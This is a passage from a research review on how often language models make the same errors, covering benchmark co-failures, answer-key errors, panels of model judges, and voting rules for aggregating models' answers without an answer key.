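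A separate experiment in *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Liu's grading program also accepted answers that were mathematically equal to the key but written differently. Qwen3-235B answered each of the 500 problems twelve times and got all but seven (98.6%) right at least once, so it must have solved at least ten of Chen's 17 problems. Chen's pool also contains a version of Qwen3-235B. Qwen and 66 other models may have all got each of those ten problems wrong when Chen tested them, but strict grading seems a likelier explanation for many of them.

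The programming result is more trustworthy on this point because Chen ran the models' programs against tests and kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models still failed the same five of the 63 problems. The prediction based on every pair's correlation was about three, but five problems are too few to say much about the size of the excess.

### Why GPQA gave two different results

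GPQA has no co-failures in one row of that table and the highest rate in another. Both rows use the same science questions, but for the free-response test Chen removed the four options and asked the models to write their own answers. A panel of five AI judges compared these with the answer key. For the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

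The main reason is that options allow lucky guesses. If none of 52 models can solve a four-option question and all guess at random, the chance that they all miss is 0.75⁵², or about three in ten million. At least one will almost certainly guess right, so the question will not count as a co-failure. Without options, a lucky guess is very unlikely. The same arithmetic may explain why MMLU-Pro did show some co-failures despite being multiple choice. Fifteen models guessing at random among ten options would all miss about a fifth of the time.

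Panel size also matters, and Chen's comparison reduced it from 52 models to 18 while also changing the format. In an exploratory test by Ding on multiple-choice GPQA, a small panel of GPT-4.1 and three Claude models were all wrong on six of 46 questions, or 13%.

The 12.7% figure also depends on how many judges had to accept a written answer for it to count as right. The rule was a majority of the five. The rate would have been 3.8% if one judge's approval had been enough, and 24.1% if all five had needed to approve. It was above zero under every rule, so changing the format did reveal failures that guessing had hidden, but the number of those failures is uncertain.

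A router that picked the right model on every question could turn those lucky guesses into correct answers, but a user has no way to tell which model guessed correctly. The near-zero rate on multiple-choice questions is therefore not very reassuring for someone deciding how far to trust an agreed answer.

### What makes models fail together

When two models give the same wrong answer, the remedy depends on the cause. A model from another company may avoid a mistake that comes from one company's training, but probably not one that comes from the question itself. If the answer key is wrong, the models may not have made a mistake.

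Errors in a benchmark's answer key create false evidence of shared mistakes, because models that all find the right answer appear to agree on a wrong one. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looked at three models' answers to MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions, every usable answer was the same and differed from the key. That is roughly the rate at which people have found errors in MMStar's key. But real shared mistakes could produce the same result, since when two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. Later benchmarks have also copied faulty answers from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026).

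On six of 198 GPQA questions, four models from different companies gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Liu checked these by hand and found that two were grading mistakes, in which the models' answer matched the key in different wording. Liu counts the other four as real errors, each due to a convention or assumption that all the models shared. That count may be too high, because in one of the four the models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole and the key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which Liu describes as the same quantity.

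But errors in the answer key cannot explain all the shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates, without answer options. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, and removing those questions changed the models' average error by only 5.3%. Wrong keys matter much more for co-failure rates, because a few can account for most of the questions that every model "misses".

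Models' habits with answer letters, such as avoiding D, seem to explain little of their agreement. Randomly pairing answers to different questions, which preserves any such habits, lowered the match rate in the MMStar audit from 64–74% to 26–27%. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain letters, and it came mostly from one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

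Question difficulty is harder to rule out as a cause of shared errors. For example, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figure comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

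That leaves shared data and similar training. If these were the main cause, models from the same family should make much more similar errors than models from different families. They are more similar, but not by much:

| Error correlation | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, five benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
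| Gorbett and colleagues, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The last row is from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They tested 15 open models with *probes*, simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. They also showed why a lower correlation may not help much. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

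$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each have an error rate of 10%, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of cases in which both are wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Using two models from the same family with error rates of 8% would lower it by about as much. In the experiment, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second type of probe, the different-family pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%).

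Most of the correlation therefore remains when the models come from different companies. Shared difficulty could explain this, but so could the companies training on much the same text. Goel and colleagues found some signs that training matters. Before *instruction tuning*, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, Falcon3 had a CAPA of 0.04 with Llama 3.1 and 0.02 with Mistral. The scores between the instruction-tuned versions were 0.17 and 0.16. Before instruction tuning, a Falcon model with a different internal design, known as Mamba, was also more similar to the ordinary Falcon model (0.06) than to Llama or Mistral (0.02 and 0.01). These comparisons cover only a few models, and none changed the training data while keeping everything else the same.

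### Whether stronger models err more alike

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. If the trend reflects how the models work, agreement between the best models is becoming weaker evidence for any given level of accuracy. But more accurate models may look more alike only because of which questions they still get wrong.

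Suppose that 20% of four-option questions are hard in an ordinary way, so mistaken models scatter evenly over the three wrong options, and another 10% contain a decoy that every mistaken model picks. Two weak models that miss all of these questions give the same wrong answer on 56% of them on average. Two stronger models that miss only the decoy questions give the same wrong answer every time they err. The stronger models' rate is higher because they no longer miss the ordinary questions, even though the decoys mislead weak models just as consistently.

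Errors in the answer key can produce the same trend. Suppose that the key to a four-option multiple-choice test is wrong on 3% of questions, and that two models err independently and at random. If each truly errs on 30% of questions, they will appear to give the same wrong answer on 40% of the questions they both "miss". If each truly errs on only 5%, the figure rises to 89%, because most of the questions they both "miss" now have a wrong key.

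To check whether similarity depended on difficulty, Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models got them right. Similarity was about the same at every level, with a slight rise on the hardest questions. But they averaged over weak and strong models at each level, so the check does not show whether strong models are more alike than weak ones on equally hard questions.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, returned to the same leaderboards with a different idea of what independent models would do. CAPA's expected agreement treats every question as equally hard. They instead used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing, in which the chance that model j is right on question i depends on both:

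$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. They fitted the formula to each answer option separately to also account for wrong options that models often choose. Once they included difficulty, most of the extra correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

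This does not prove that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the formula attributes the shared failures to the questions' difficulty. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models on Helm, which seemed uncorrelated when analyzed alone. As the researchers added other companies' models, some questions turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's, and the correlation appeared. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

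Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the similarity among models on the Hugging Face leaderboard is real, because the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and origins better than their skill at particular subjects. On Helm, they could not tell whether the models erred independently or were all too alike for the method to detect the similarity. They looked only at the overall amount of correlation, so whether it grows with accuracy is still an open question.

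A direct test would compare strong and weak pairs of models on equally hard questions, using a checked answer key and a varied set of other models to estimate difficulty. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* comes close to this design. For each pair among 38 models, it used the other 36 to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were. On all ten benchmarks, pairs that wrote more differently on unrelated prompts shared fewer wrong answers than other pairs of similar accuracy, though the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. Difficulty alone could not explain this, because every pair faced the same questions. But the study held accuracy fixed to isolate the effect of writing differently, so it cannot show whether stronger models make more of the same mistakes.

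Another approach removes difficulty altogether, for example by asking models about random strings that have no right answer. Training models on different data while keeping their accuracy equal would provide the strongest evidence, but Goel and colleagues note that making a model less similar to others without making it worse is an unsolved problem.

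## How panels of models perform in practice

People also use panels for tasks where the standard is human judgment or a later outcome, such as grading chatbots' answers, forecasting events and sorting recordings. Several studies have scored panels on such tasks, and whether a panel looks worthwhile depends largely on which single model the study compares it with.

### The first jury of models

*Replacing Judges with Juries*, from the AI company Cohere, proposed a panel of models as an alternative to GPT-4, the large OpenAI model that most developers then used to grade other models. The panel had three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each judge was given a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and voted on whether the model's answer was correct. The paper compared these verdicts with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is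 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Question set | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on all three datasets, and it cost less than a seventh as much. But most of its advantage in agreement came from the individual members rather than from voting. On the first two datasets, each member on its own also beat GPT-4, and voting added at most 0.014 to the best member's score. GPT-4's low scores were partly due to its prompt. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

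In another test, the judges ranked chatbots, and the paper compared their rankings with one based on public votes. The panel's ranking was closest to the public one, with a rank correlation of 0.778, compared with 0.730 for its best member and 0.667 for GPT-4. If the ranking covered the nine models that the paper describes, the panel put 32 of the 36 pairs in the same order as the public vote, only two more than GPT-4.

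The panel's marks were also less biased toward particular models. On one question set, each model that also served as a judge gave itself higher marks than any other judge did. Across the models being graded, the gap between the panel's marks and human marks had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5's marks.

### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a larger panel on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. The nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the items pair two sentences, and the judge must say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as the right answer.

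On the main dataset, MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones by the formula for effective votes, and five of them were already worth 1.96 on average. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, whereas Kohli's model of independent judges predicted about 94%.

That prediction takes each pattern of votes, works out how often independent judges who voted that way would be right, and averages over the patterns the real panel produced. It is therefore the accuracy that someone who assumed independence would have inferred from these votes. The results for each pattern show how wrong that person would have been:

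| Votes | Items | Majority was right | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 79% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 63% | 99% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 65% | 94% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 47% | 72% |

On the other 111 items, the votes were spread over all three labels.

Unanimity was still useful evidence, since it was about 3.9 times as likely when the majority was right as when it was wrong. Unanimous votes were right 91% of the time, compared with 79% for votes with a single dissent, so unanimity was not "too good to be true" here. All nine judges were right on 290 items, so the dataset probably has enough easy items to prevent that paradox. The 8–1 and 7–2 votes are more misleading because they look decisive, yet a 7–2 majority was right less often than the average judge.

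Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the amount of randomness in the replies made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason in writing first made their errors more alike, and the majority's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

### Hard items and shared mistakes

Some of this correlation must come from items that are hard for everyone. To measure difficulty, Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed, then measured each judge's error rate within each group. Simulated judges with the same error rates then voted independently, so only the difficulty of the items could make their errors correlate. Difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three.

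In another test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among the items in the same group. This kept every judge's error rate and its relation to difficulty but removed any other connection between the judges' errors. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles reached 0.39.

Both tests adjust only for how hard items are for people, so an item that is easy for people but hard for every model still counts as a shared mistake. Jo and colleagues, who estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, had the opposite problem. Kohli's result is better read as showing that models fail together on items that human disagreement doesn't identify as hard. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

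Kohli estimates that people would do better, with 5.79 effective votes on MNLI and 4.78 and 4.03 on the other two datasets. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the 100 that people had given. The same 100 labels defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people made would have counted as correct, and people could never look jointly wrong in the way that models could.

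### When people disagree about the answer

Treating the most common human label as the truth is reasonable when 95 people out of 100 chose it, but much less so when 45 did. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, and 36 of these came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "right" label. On average, 35% had chosen the panel's answer. Some of these failures may be reasonable minority readings.

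Other errors look like a shared tendency to choose "contradiction". The panel wrongly chose that label on 26 of the 51 items, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of the dataset. Exact ties between human labels matter little, since reversing all of them changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

A fairer test on ambiguous items is to compare the spread of the panel's votes with the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a representative panel should split in about the same way. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, made this comparison for 32 models on the same three datasets. They asked how many randomly drawn people would match the full range of human opinion as closely as the models did. The answers were 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4, and adding more models of the same kind could raise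 them only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. This measure gives credit for minority readings, so ambiguity cannot explain all of the panel's weakness.

When Li and colleagues scored each answer simply as right or wrong, the 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 independent votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges.

Kohli's panel did no better on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot replies and are scored against a fixed answer key. The panel was worth 1.99 votes. Its majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while its best judge was right 95.5%.

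### What better weighting recovered

Equal votes may waste what the better judges know, so Kohli tried other ways to combine the votes. One method estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, and another weights judges by their accuracy on items with known answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges on any of the four datasets. A method that also used the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on one of the other datasets.

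Kohli goes too far in concluding that correlated judges are the bottleneck however their votes are combined. Using only the best of the nine judges would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, the second dataset of sentence pairs, and 41% on RewardBench. The votes contained more information than these methods extracted, although a user would have needed to know which judge to follow.

Shared errors also affect decisions about which AI system is better. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better when the judges were treated as independent, but the difference was not significant after accounting for shared errors.

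*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three juries that each took the median of several judges' scores. None reliably beat the most accurate single judge on any dataset, even with stronger language models as judges.

### Law, forecasts and stocks

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had checked. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A majority vote of 15 independent models with average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

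At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. This is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers, because lucky guesses inflate the figure, as they did on GPQA. If 15 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The five questions that every model missed are also poor evidence of a shared blind spot. One required a document the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and the answer to another depended on a disputed legal doctrine.

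Forecasting gives a more encouraging result for panels, even though the three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* made very similar errors. The paper measured each forecaster's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its forecasts and the outcomes. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Claude scored 0.161, Gemini 0.182 and GPT-4o 0.183. The combined forecast of the people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, scored 0.084.

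The paper did not score a combined forecast from the three models, but its figures are enough to calculate the score. The squared error of an average depends only on each model's score, its average error and the correlations between errors. A simple average of the three forecasts would have scored about 0.150, better than any of the models alone but much worse than the people. The people could update their forecasts as news arrived, whereas the models saw only the question and some background. Some of the models had probably also seen outcomes during training. Removing the questions most suspected of this made every score worse but barely changed the average error correlation, which went from 0.77 to 0.78.

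The models in Zhang's stock-market panel almost never disagreed, and their majority was no more accurate than the average member. In calm markets, a unanimous Buy was right 61.9% of the time, but 53.2% of all the stocks' 20-day returns were positive. Against that base rate, a unanimous Buy has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4.

Zhang's way of counting calls may exaggerate how alike the models are. DeepSeek made 205 Sell calls, far more than the other two models, but the study does not count Hold as a call. If DeepSeek output Sell while another model output Hold, the comparison leaves out that disagreement.

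### A vote that beat every member

Liu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, studied how much of the speaking time at American city council meetings went to the public. Their system used the audio to classify each speaker as an official or a member of the public. They tested it on 1,761 speakers in five cities, using the majority view of three human listeners as the right answer.

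All three voters were the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each received different information. The first received audio of the speaker along with five labeled examples from a fixed collection. The second received audio of the speaker with examples from people who spoke at about the same time in the same meeting, using labels the model had guessed in an earlier round. The third received audio of the speaker between the previous speaker and the next one, also with guessed labels. Alone, the voters were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time.

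The vote clearly outperformed two of its members, but its one-point lead over the best could be due to chance (p = 0.097). The error counts that Liu and colleagues report imply that the vote corrected about 56 of the best member's mistakes and introduced about 39 new ones. It could correct mistakes because 24% to 30% of each member's errors were unique to that member.

Even here, agreement was much weaker evidence than independence would imply. By the same counts, the three members agreed on about 82% of speakers and were right on about 92% of those. Independent voters with the same accuracies would have been right 99.5% of the time when they agreed. Liu and colleagues chose the voting method using the same speakers on which they report its accuracy, but they had good reason to think this made little difference, because the vote scored 87.8% and 87.4% on two random halves of the meetings.

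### The average member and the best member

These studies reach different verdicts partly because they use different baselines.

| Task | Average member | Combined answer | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI), 9 models | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Council speakers, 3 versions of one model | 85.5% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Forecasts, 3 models (lower is better) | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.161 |

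A user who picked one of the models at random could expect the average member's score. All four combined answers beat that score. The squared error of an averaged forecast can never exceed the average of the members' squared errors, however correlated the forecasts are. Majority votes have no such guarantee, as the stock-market panel shows, but they usually beat the average member if most members are right on most questions.

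A user who knew which model was best could use it alone and get its score. A panel's vote can easily score lower, because the weaker models can outvote the best one. In the Colombian law study, the best model had one vote in 15, the same as a model that was right only 58% of the time. The problem is worse when the weaker models share errors, because they then tend to vote together against the best model.

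*Replacing Judges with Juries* mainly compared its panel with GPT-4. That comparison is neither of these tests, because GPT-4 was not on the panel. GPT-4 also turned out to be weak at the task. Kohli describes the paper as comparing its panel with the average judge, but that was not its main comparison.

Comparing a panel with its best member is also slightly unfair to the panel. Researchers usually identify the best member from the same questions on which they report its score, so luck inflates that score. If nine judges each had a true accuracy of 70%, with errors as correlated as those on MNLI, the top scorer on 1,000 items would get about 71.7% on average. This inflation can matter when the panel and its best member are nearly tied, but it is too small to explain the best member's six-point lead in the law study.

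Neither reputation nor results from a similar task reliably identify a panel's best member in advance. GPT-4 was the most powerful judge in the Cohere study but the least accurate on Natural Questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Kohli's best judge on SNLI, where it was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. On MNLI, which uses the same three labels, it was right 68.3% of the time, less often than the panel.

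The choice was easier in Colombian law, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more accurate than every other model and the models ranked similarly across areas of law. Their ranking on multiple-choice questions also closely matched their ranking on written answers (rank correlation 0.94). A user with a few hundred checked questions from the right field could probably have found the best model, or one close to it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise recommends using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and shared mistakes before choosing how to combine their votes.

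Qwen3-32B alone was as accurate on MNLI as the whole panel of nine, but a single model gives the user no votes to compare. The panel's votes separated 319 items on which the panel's answer was right 91% of the time from 681 on which it was right 63% of the time.

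## Attempts to detect false agreement without an answer key

The shared errors described so far were measured using an answer key. But people mostly consult panels about questions that have no key. They would need to use the replies themselves to recognize *false agreement*, in which agents accept the same false claim or give the same wrong answer.

Votes alone cannot reveal false agreement. For any record of yes-or-no votes, one possible answer key makes the majority right on every question and the opposite key makes it wrong on every question, and the votes fit both equally well. The dissent deficit has the same limit, since too little disagreement suggests a common cause but doesn't show whether that cause leads agents to the truth. Detecting false agreement requires an assumption about how agents err or information besides their votes.

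### Asking what others will answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer it. Their rule picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of people to agree with them. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, so they say no, but they know that the mistake is common and predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% actually say yes, so "no" is more popular than people predicted, and the rule picks it.

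The rule works only if an informed minority foresees the majority's error. If the people who knew about Harrisburg had assumed that nearly everyone else knew too, and had predicted only 10% yes votes, the average prediction would have been 78%. The actual yes vote of 80% would have exceeded that, and the rule would have picked the wrong answer.

Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model of two questions whose respondents reason perfectly:

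| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, so no rule that uses only those can get both questions right. The predictions differ because respondents know roughly how people would vote if the answer were yes and if it were no. For Philadelphia, 95% would say yes if the answer were yes, and 67% would if it were no. For Columbia, the figures are 67% and 17%. Respondents do not know which answer is correct, so their predictions fall between the two figures. The actual 67% vote is therefore lower than predicted for Philadelphia and higher than predicted for Columbia.

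When tested with people, the rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The reduction was 48% for state capitals, where an informed minority is likely, but only 14% for general knowledge.

### Five voting rules for language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether the rule also works for language models. They gave five open models, from the small Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, four sets of yes-or-no or true-or-false questions. Three of the sets had 100 questions each. BoolQ asks about facts, Com2Sense tests common sense, and a new forecasting set covers events that happened after the models' training. The fourth set had 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators discarded questions that leading models could already answer.

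For each question, the researchers drew 25 samples from each model at each of two temperatures. They also asked for the model's confidence and for a prediction of how language models would vote. They then compared five ways of choosing an answer:

- Majority voting.
- Taking the single most confident reply.
- Weighting votes by confidence.
- Weighting votes by predicted popularity.
- Taking the surprisingly popular answer.

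Averaged over the models at the higher temperature, the accuracies were:

| | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Forecasts | Com2Sense (four models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 20% | 72% | 51% | 64% |
| Majority | 19% | 74% | 50% | 46% |
| Most confident reply | 16% | 72% | 52% | 48% |
| Weighted by confidence | 16% | 74% | 51% | 46% |
| Weighted by predicted popularity | 19% | 72% | 49% | 44% |
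| Surprisingly popular | 19% | 74% | 50% | 50% |

No rule consistently beat a single sample. Pooling all five models' answers, which gave 125 votes per question, produced no rule that consistently beat majority voting. The experiment had too few questions to reliably detect gains of a few percentage points, but it rules out a gain close to the 18 points that self-consistency added on grade-school math.

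The large drops on Com2Sense are probably not real. A majority can be much less accurate than a single sample only if the model is fairly evenly split on many questions that the majority gets wrong. Such narrow majorities should often have changed with the temperature, but they did so in only 1.5% of cases. The drops seem more likely to come from a difference in how the researchers scored single samples and votes.

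On Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the opposite of the pooled models' surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Doing so was no better than chance on the other sets, so a user without an answer key would not know when to reverse the rule.

The rule's need for a better-informed minority explains much of this. Samples from one model all come from the same training, so a minority answer usually reflects random variation rather than better information. A group of different models could include an informed minority, but these five rarely seemed to. The models were much better at predicting how models would vote than at judging whether their own answers were right. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using predicted agreement to flag questions for an outside check rather than to choose answers.

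They also sampled 200 answers per problem on two sets of math problems, MATH and AIME, and looked at the problems where the most frequent answer was wrong. On MATH, that answer made up 65–87% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, compared with 20–63% on AIME. MATH problems are not multiple-choice, so these results show that wrong answers can cluster even when many answers are possible.

### Agreement about random strings

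To see whether models agree even when there is nothing to know, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35.

A fixed preference for the same letters cannot explain the result by itself, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected from each model's letter frequencies. Suppose two models each choose C 70% of the time and each of the other three letters 10% of the time, regardless of the string. They would agree on 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 52% of strings. This equals the agreement expected from their letter frequencies, so kappa is zero.

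Letter preferences also vary between models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of two-option questions, GPT-3.5 chose A 76% of the time, while the small Qwen2.5-3B chose it only 21% of the time. GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B were all within two percentage points of 50%.

A kappa above zero means the models reacted to the particular string in similar ways. They may have tended to pick a letter they had just seen in the string, since about three-quarters of such strings contain a capital A, B, C or D. If two models followed the same cue on 35% of strings and chose independently on the rest, with all four letters equally common, kappa would be 0.35. Removing those letters from the strings would test this explanation.

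Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models share biases that do not come from shared knowledge. The experiment supports this conclusion but does not show that the same biases cause the models' mistakes on real questions.

### Learning whom to trust from who agrees with whom

Majority voting gives a weak agent as much say as a strong one. Ai and colleagues prove that if agents err independently once the truth is fixed, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability x on questions with K options is

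$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

On a yes-or-no question, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. The strong agent can then overrule two weak ones that would outvote it under majority voting.

If agents err independently, their accuracy, and therefore these weights, can be estimated from agreement alone, without an answer key. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions and are equally accurate whichever answer is true. If an agent is right with probability x, define its *edge* as e = 2x − 1. Two agents then agree with probability (1 + e₁e₂)/2. Suppose A and B agree on 66% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%. The products of their edges are then 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. The square of A's edge is 0.32 × 0.16/0.08 = 0.64, so its edge is 0.8 and it is right 90% of the time. The same method shows that B is right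 70% of the time and C 60%.

The same agreement rates would fit agents that are right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time. The method rules this out by assuming that every agent does better than guessing.

The calculation fails when agents share errors. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are copies of each other and right only 60% of the time. A agrees with each copy on 58% of questions, and the copies always agree. The calculation then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100% and A's at 58%, so the weighted vote follows the copies.

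One method from Ai and colleagues searches for the agent accuracies that best reproduce the observed agreement rates. Another, *inverse surprising popularity*, gives more weight to agents whose answers better predict the other agents' answers. In their example, four agents answer a two-option question. Two are always right and two flip coins. The method gives the accurate agents a weight of 4/3 and the coin-flippers a weight of 1, so the panel is always right. Majority voting is right 7/8 of the time, because it breaks the tie at random when both coin-flippers are wrong.

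They also tested a version of the original surprisingly popular rule that replaces people's predictions with past agreement rates. In the same example, it lowers the accurate agents' weight to 2/3, and the panel is right only 3/4 of the time. Past agreement rates don't reveal an informed minority that foresees the others' mistakes, and if the agents are independent, those that best predict the others are the most accurate ones.

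The learned weights beat majority voting in tests with GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4:

| Task | Majority | Learned weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal health program | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The method that reproduces agreement rates beat majority voting in 47 of 48 cases across 16 panels and the three tasks, though the gains were small.

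It helped less with shared mistakes. On the 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, it raised accuracy from 17% to 25%. Some of that gain probably came from 2–2 ties, which majority voting breaks at random.

Adding a weaker model from each of the four families reduced the accuracy of the vote with learned weights on MMLU from 90.4% to about 88.5%. Extra agents could never make the panel less accurate if the agents erred independently and the weights were exactly right, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. The weighted vote was still more accurate than the eight-model majority, which was right 87.2% of the time.

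### Treating dependence as information

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the independence assumption. They borrow the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets, where neighboring atoms tend to line up. If J is 1 when a judge votes yes and 0 when it votes no, and the correct answer is y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

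$$\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Big)$$

Here h controls how readily each judge votes yes. W is the *coupling* between two judges and is positive if they tend to vote yes together and negative if they tend not to. Both h and W can depend on the correct answer.

A panel's pattern of votes can be informative even when no single vote is. Suppose that two judges always agree when the correct answer is yes, both voting yes half the time and both voting no the other half. When the correct answer is no, they always disagree. Each judge votes yes half the time in both cases, so the answer can't be inferred from one vote, but it can always be inferred by comparing the two. Even two "no" votes show that the correct answer is yes.

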